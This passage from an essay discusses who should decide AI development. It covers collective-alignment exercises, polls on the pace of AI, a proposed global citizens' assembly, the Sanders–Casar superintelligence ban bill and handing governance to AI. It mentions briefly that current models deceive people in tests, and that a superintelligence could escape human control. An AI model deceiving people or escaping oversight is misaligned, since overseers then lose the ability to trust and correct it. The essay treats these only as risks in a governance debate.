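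### Who set the questions and made the decisions

Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more freedom than those in OpenAI's, because they could propose their own rules instead of only reacting to requests the company had selected. But moderators removed proposals that Anthropic could not implement by training a model on a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The same test would have excluded a proposal that Anthropic stop building larger models.

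The researchers tried to limit their own influence. Several people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus, and the organisers published the data and code so that others could try a different cut-off. Publishing these lets outsiders catch a company that misreports the public's answers, but it doesn't stop a company from reporting them accurately and then ignoring them.

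OpenAI defends its right to reject answers by saying that participants judged each reply by itself. Someone who sees one harmless political message may not consider the effect of a campaign sending ten million different ones. This is a good reason to hesitate, but OpenAI itself decided whether the reason was good enough. It could have explained the danger to the same participants and asked them again. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them, and that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy.

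None of the companies promised to follow the answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but a survey that the company may overrule cannot do that. As a modest improvement, developers could publish a reason for every popular proposal they reject and let participants respond. They could go further by agreeing in advance that certain rules take effect if enough people support them, with a narrow safety exception that someone outside the company has to approve.

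### Were any of these major decisions?

None of the exercises asked the public whether a company should build AGI, train a larger model or release one.

| Exercise | What people considered | What the company did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Rules for models, chosen by each team | Set up a team to continue the work |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Principles for a chatbot | Trained an experimental model and added one principle to Claude 3's constitution |
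| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Replies to sensitive requests | Revised the Model Spec but rejected or postponed two popular changes |
| OpenAI's criteria, 2026 | What a good reply should contain | Published data and compared its models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Hopes and fears about AI | Published the findings |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | How an AI could have good character | Tried a new tool in internal tests |

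Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a developer's organisational or governance decisions, and they warn that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

Rules written for a chatbot could matter much more if a company used them to train AGI. One rule on the public's list is to prefer the answer "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which mattered little in 2023 but would matter enormously for a superintelligence. However, none of the organisers' starting statements covered whether an AI should obey its developer or a government. One covered whether it should obey the user, but that statement did not make the final list.

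A pilot in June 2023 came closest to a decision about building AI. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked 1,000 people in the United States which risks from AI worried them most, using All Our Ideas, a website that ranks ideas by having people choose between two at a time. A speech on the website of PDIS, a digital innovation team in Taiwan's government, describes the survey and a later online forum whose agenda the participants helped to set. The resulting priorities were supposed to inform "model evaluations and release criteria", according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. They could have led OpenAI to test its models for dangers that its own staff would have ranked lower. But OpenAI could have tested for every danger on the list and still released any model it liked, because the ranking didn't specify how much risk was too much.

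## Letting the public decide whether and how fast to build

OpenAI and Anthropic asked people how a chatbot should behave, but kept the decision about whether to build AGI for themselves. Some campaigners and scholars want the public to make that decision too, or at least to decide how fast to build it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* includes the text, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" for it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it.

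The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the text they signed in a draft US Senate bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

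Under the Statement, scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe and the public whether it was worth having. The ban would stay in place while people were undecided. For example, if 45% of people wanted superintelligence, 35% opposed it and 20% did not know, it would have more supporters than opponents but not strong support.

The Statement does not define "strong", explain how to measure support, or specify which country's public would count. A poll is quick, but people may answer after only a few seconds' thought. A referendum gives them a reason to think, but reduces the question to yes or no. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent a population, has time to hear evidence and debate it, but most people never take part in one.

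*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz) reports that polling by the statement's organisers found 64% agreement with their position and 5% support for the status quo. When their survey asked who should decide whether advanced AI goes ahead, international scientific organisations came first and AI companies fourth (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Campaigners commissioned these questions, so polls by news organisations and universities are better evidence.

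### What Americans have told pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls. The table adds a sixth, by Reuters and Ipsos, reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), and shortens most of the questions.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
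| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Should US companies stop AI development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 17–20 | 1,277 adults, ±3 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
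| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

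Every poll found a majority who wanted to go slower or thought AI was moving too fast, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. In polls about a week apart, Quinnipiac found 77% for stopping or slowing down and CBS found 55%, a gap too large to be chance. Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping or slowing down only until somebody had evaluated the systems' safety, and a temporary halt with a good reason is easier to support than an open-ended one.

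Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with published party figures. In three of those polls, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should stop or slow down. Some people evidently dislike the pace but do not want anyone to do much about it.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important. Respondents had to choose between the two, whereas many politicians promise both.

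These polls do not show that the public wants to make the decision itself. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies, while 35% were unsure. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge a particular policy. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not said whether to delay it by a month or ten years, or what to do if China refuses to slow down.

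### The stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, both support citizens' assemblies. On September 23, 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, they proposed a global one. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the heads of AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, even though Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call. American companies say that China would win if they slowed, and each government fears that the other would use any restraint to get ahead. The rivalry between countries therefore gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other.

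Landemore and Tang compare both races to a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare.

In the table, the stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents whatever a country can gain by racing. The numbers are invented.

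| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US slows down** | Each gets 4 | The US gets 0, China gets 2 |
| **The US races** | The US gets 2, China gets 0 | Each gets 2 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. At these values, each country should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The more parties there are, the more each must trust the others before it slows down. Suppose four companies and two governments must all slow down, and each thinks every other party is 80% likely to do so. The chance that all five others slow down is only about 33%, so each party expects 1.3 points from slowing down and 2 from racing. All six would race, even though they all prefer the slowdown and expect any given rival to join it. For slowing down to be worthwhile, each would need to be about 87% sure of each of the others.

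### Why verification needs a witness

Inspections can raise that confidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies engage these evaluators and define the thresholds for acceptable risk. A rival company has little reason to believe the result, and a rival government has even less. If METR reported that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace, officials in Beijing might suspect an American nonprofit of covering for an American company, and they would not trust the US Commerce Department any more than METR.

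Landemore and Tang therefore want both verification and a witness that every side can believe. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Most of its members would come from countries with no frontier developer and would have little reason to help either side win.

The assembly's members would still depend on evaluators for their facts, because a randomly chosen farmer or nurse cannot tell from a data centre's records whether a training run broke the rules. They would also need to see more than the public does. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and would be even less willing to show it to hundreds of strangers. A practical version might let the assembly choose and question the evaluators, while a few technical experts from different countries examined the secret material.

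A deeper problem is that somebody may prefer winning alone to a shared slowdown. In September, Trump said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and promised to keep the American lead (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). If that is his preference, no witness can change his mind. The assembly would first have to persuade him, or the voters, that winning such a race is dangerous.

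### Seats and powers

Choosing assembly members by lot keeps governments and companies from picking their friends, but the organisers still have to decide how to divide the seats among countries. If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 180, China 170, the United States 40 and Kenya 7. Americans might not trust an assembly with four times as many Chinese members as American ones, especially if the Chinese members could not safely disagree with their government. Giving every country the same number of seats would give Tuvalu as many members as India.

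The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change used two lotteries to choose its members. The first drew 100 places on the map, with populous areas more likely to come up, and local groups found candidates near each place. The second picked the members from those candidates. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a more lasting global assembly, also starting with climate. It might be able to take up AI sooner than an entirely new body.

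An assembly has no army or courts, so others have to carry out its conclusions. Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, compares the force of a public "constitution" for AI to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Courts could not enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it. A country that ignored it would lose respect, and might also lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips.

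These penalties are weakest against the countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips, so other countries can hardly threaten to cut the United States off from them. China already faces American export controls. Only governments could impose the penalties, so even an assembly that reached its conclusions independently would need governments to act on them. A stronger arrangement would be a treaty under which an adverse finding from the assembly automatically triggered inspections or a pause.

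### What earlier assemblies achieved

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Most dealt with local or national questions such as planning, drugs and climate change. Four well-known ones had widely different outcomes.

| Assembly | Members chosen by lot | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
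| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 | A new voting system | 57.7% voted for it in a referendum that required 60% |
| Ireland, 2016–17 | 99 | Legal abortion | 66.4% voted to remove the constitutional ban in 2018 |
| France, 2019–20 | 150 | 149 climate measures | The president rejected three at once, and the government weakened others |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | A declaration on climate change | No government had to act on it |

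The best evidence for letting ordinary people handle a hard question comes from Ireland, where politicians had avoided abortion for decades. A citizens' assembly spent five weekends on it, and 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, close to the result of the later national referendum. But an assembly cannot guarantee public support. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later assembly, after politicians had changed some of the wording.

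The influence of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on whoever receives its recommendations. In France, President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the members gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10. None of the national assemblies had to deal with a foreign rival that could gain from ignoring the result.

### The ban bill

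A legislature can act for the public without any new institution. On September 23, the day Landemore and Tang published their proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before releasing an advanced system. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

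The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, the term includes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI, and some would say today's best models already qualify. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people. Many current models can do that in tests, so regulators would have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban.

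The ban also differs from the Statement because it sets no condition for ending. If the public later wanted superintelligence and scientists agreed it was safe, Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban. Roll Call reported that Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by December. Some people who build AI supported it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it.

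### The employees' letter

Many more AI workers signed a milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On July 28 it had 1,134 signatures from staff of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By late September it had more than 1,300. The signatories wanted the United States to support an international effort to set the pace of more advanced AI development. They warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it, according to *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

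The letter asked for a mechanism that could slow AI when necessary, though news reports often described it as a call for a slowdown. Someone could sign it and still think the present pace was acceptable. The signatories do not represent the public, or even their own colleagues, but they know the technology well. Many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their warning. They also have some power while companies still need them to do the research.

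### Does the public know enough?

Few people can explain how developers train a frontier model, and fewer can judge whether an alignment technique will work. The public seems to want experts involved. According to a July report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought on average that science should get 57% of the attention in policy debates about AI and the public's values 42%.

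But experts cannot settle the whole question. Suppose scientists agreed that building superintelligence next year carried a 5% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 1% but delay cures for cancer. A computer scientist knows no better than a nurse whether the earlier cures are worth the extra risk. Similarly, under the Statement, scientists would judge safety and the public would decide whether to consent.

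Scientists disagree about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, while others consider it negligible. An assembly would have to decide whom to believe, and whoever picked the experts it heard from could push it towards either answer. Letting both sides choose some of the experts, as in a trial, would help prevent this.

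The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different objection, that scholars focus too much on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly of a thousand well-informed members may reach a wise conclusion that millions of people who heard none of the evidence refuse to accept. Parties, unions and campaigns are less representative than an assembly, but they continue after it disbands and can punish a government that ignores them.

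### Too slow, or too late?

Ireland held its referendum on abortion eighteen months after the Irish assembly first met on the subject. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI research becomes ten times as fast about eighteen months after full automation. A global assembly would also need translators, money and the cooperation of governments that do not trust each other.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly can set limits in advance and officials can then act quickly within them. For example, an assembly could decide in 2027 that a developer must pause once its AI carries out half of its research with only light supervision. Anthropic put this share at 26% for its own research in August 2026. An official could then order the pause on the day a company reached the limit, and another assembly could later review whether the official had acted legitimately.

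Landemore would start with a faster process, in which chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and language models turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft in online groups. If there was time, national assemblies and then a global one could amend or replace it. The online groups are fairly realistic, since Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to deliberate about harassment in virtual reality.

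The chatbot stage would exclude people who do not use AI. China's government would have to be persuaded, but most people there would also be left out unless Chinese companies joined in, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available in China. AI companies would also control the models that summarised everyone's views. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. An AI constitution might not be corrected if developers first used it to build a superintelligence.

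### If China does not take part

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The best Chinese model is about three months behind, so a six-month American pause could put China three months ahead if its developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from. Voters who prefer safety to leadership might change their minds if a pause resulted in a less safe system built abroad.

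This objection is strong against a long pause by one country, but weaker against preparing for a joint pause. The bill would direct the State Department to seek an international ban, and the employees' letter is also about international action. Public support could make a president's offer to China more believable, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear that the next president would abandon the agreement.

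Americans are divided about cooperating with other countries on AI. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently (Fox News, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

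### May one country's voters decide for everyone?

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but their laws cover most of the leading developers. If they voted to build superintelligence, everyone else would share the danger without having a vote. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of only 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

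A worldwide majority would only partly solve the problem. If 70% of Indians, 75% of Chinese and 35% of Americans wanted superintelligence, about 68% of the three countries' combined population would be in favour, but nearly two-thirds of Americans would have to live with a risk they had rejected. Requiring a majority in every country would protect them, but it would also let a country as small as Tuvalu block a cure that billions of people wanted.

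It seems reasonable to require wider agreement for building than for waiting. A country that pauses can start again next year, but people may be unable to regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped it. Waiting also does harm, because people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and they did not consent to the delay either. But waiting usually leaves more people able to reconsider the decision than building does.

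### Handing the decision to AI

In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over decision-making to superintelligent AI eventually, and thought that in certain circumstances it should. A superintelligence might seem better qualified to decide if people are too slow and too badly informed. Executives at other AI companies opposed the idea, and Amodei called it a "terrible idea" and denied supporting it, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* (2026). He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that the case against autocrats applies equally to AI.

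The best case for handing power to an AI is that it might be wiser than any voter and fairer than any politician. It could also enforce an agreement between countries that do not trust each other. But people would need to know that it was wise and fair before they gave it power, and researchers cannot yet establish this even for much weaker systems. If people misjudged the AI, they might have no way to take the power back. Amodei's objection would apply even if the AI governed well. People have an interest in running their own lives, and they lose something when a benevolent ruler makes every choice for them.

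Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving, designing medicines and writing software, which he was happy to automate. Much of the work of government falls between the two. A minister who always signs what an AI recommends is formally in charge but decides very little. Landemore's consultation would have the same problem, because language models would summarise what humanity wanted. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Participants would need to be able to check the summary and reject it.

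Amodei's principle is that efficiency and security cannot justify rule by an AI that nobody elected. By the same reasoning, they also cannot easily justify a few companies, including his own, deciding for everyone how soon to build one.

A harder case is a public that chooses to hand over power to AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. A permanent transfer of power to AI would be worse in one respect, because it would also bind children who had no vote. Letting an AI set the pace of development for a year, with people able to overrule it at any time, would be much easier to defend. But people would need to keep control of the data centres, the army and the courts to enforce a decision to overrule it.
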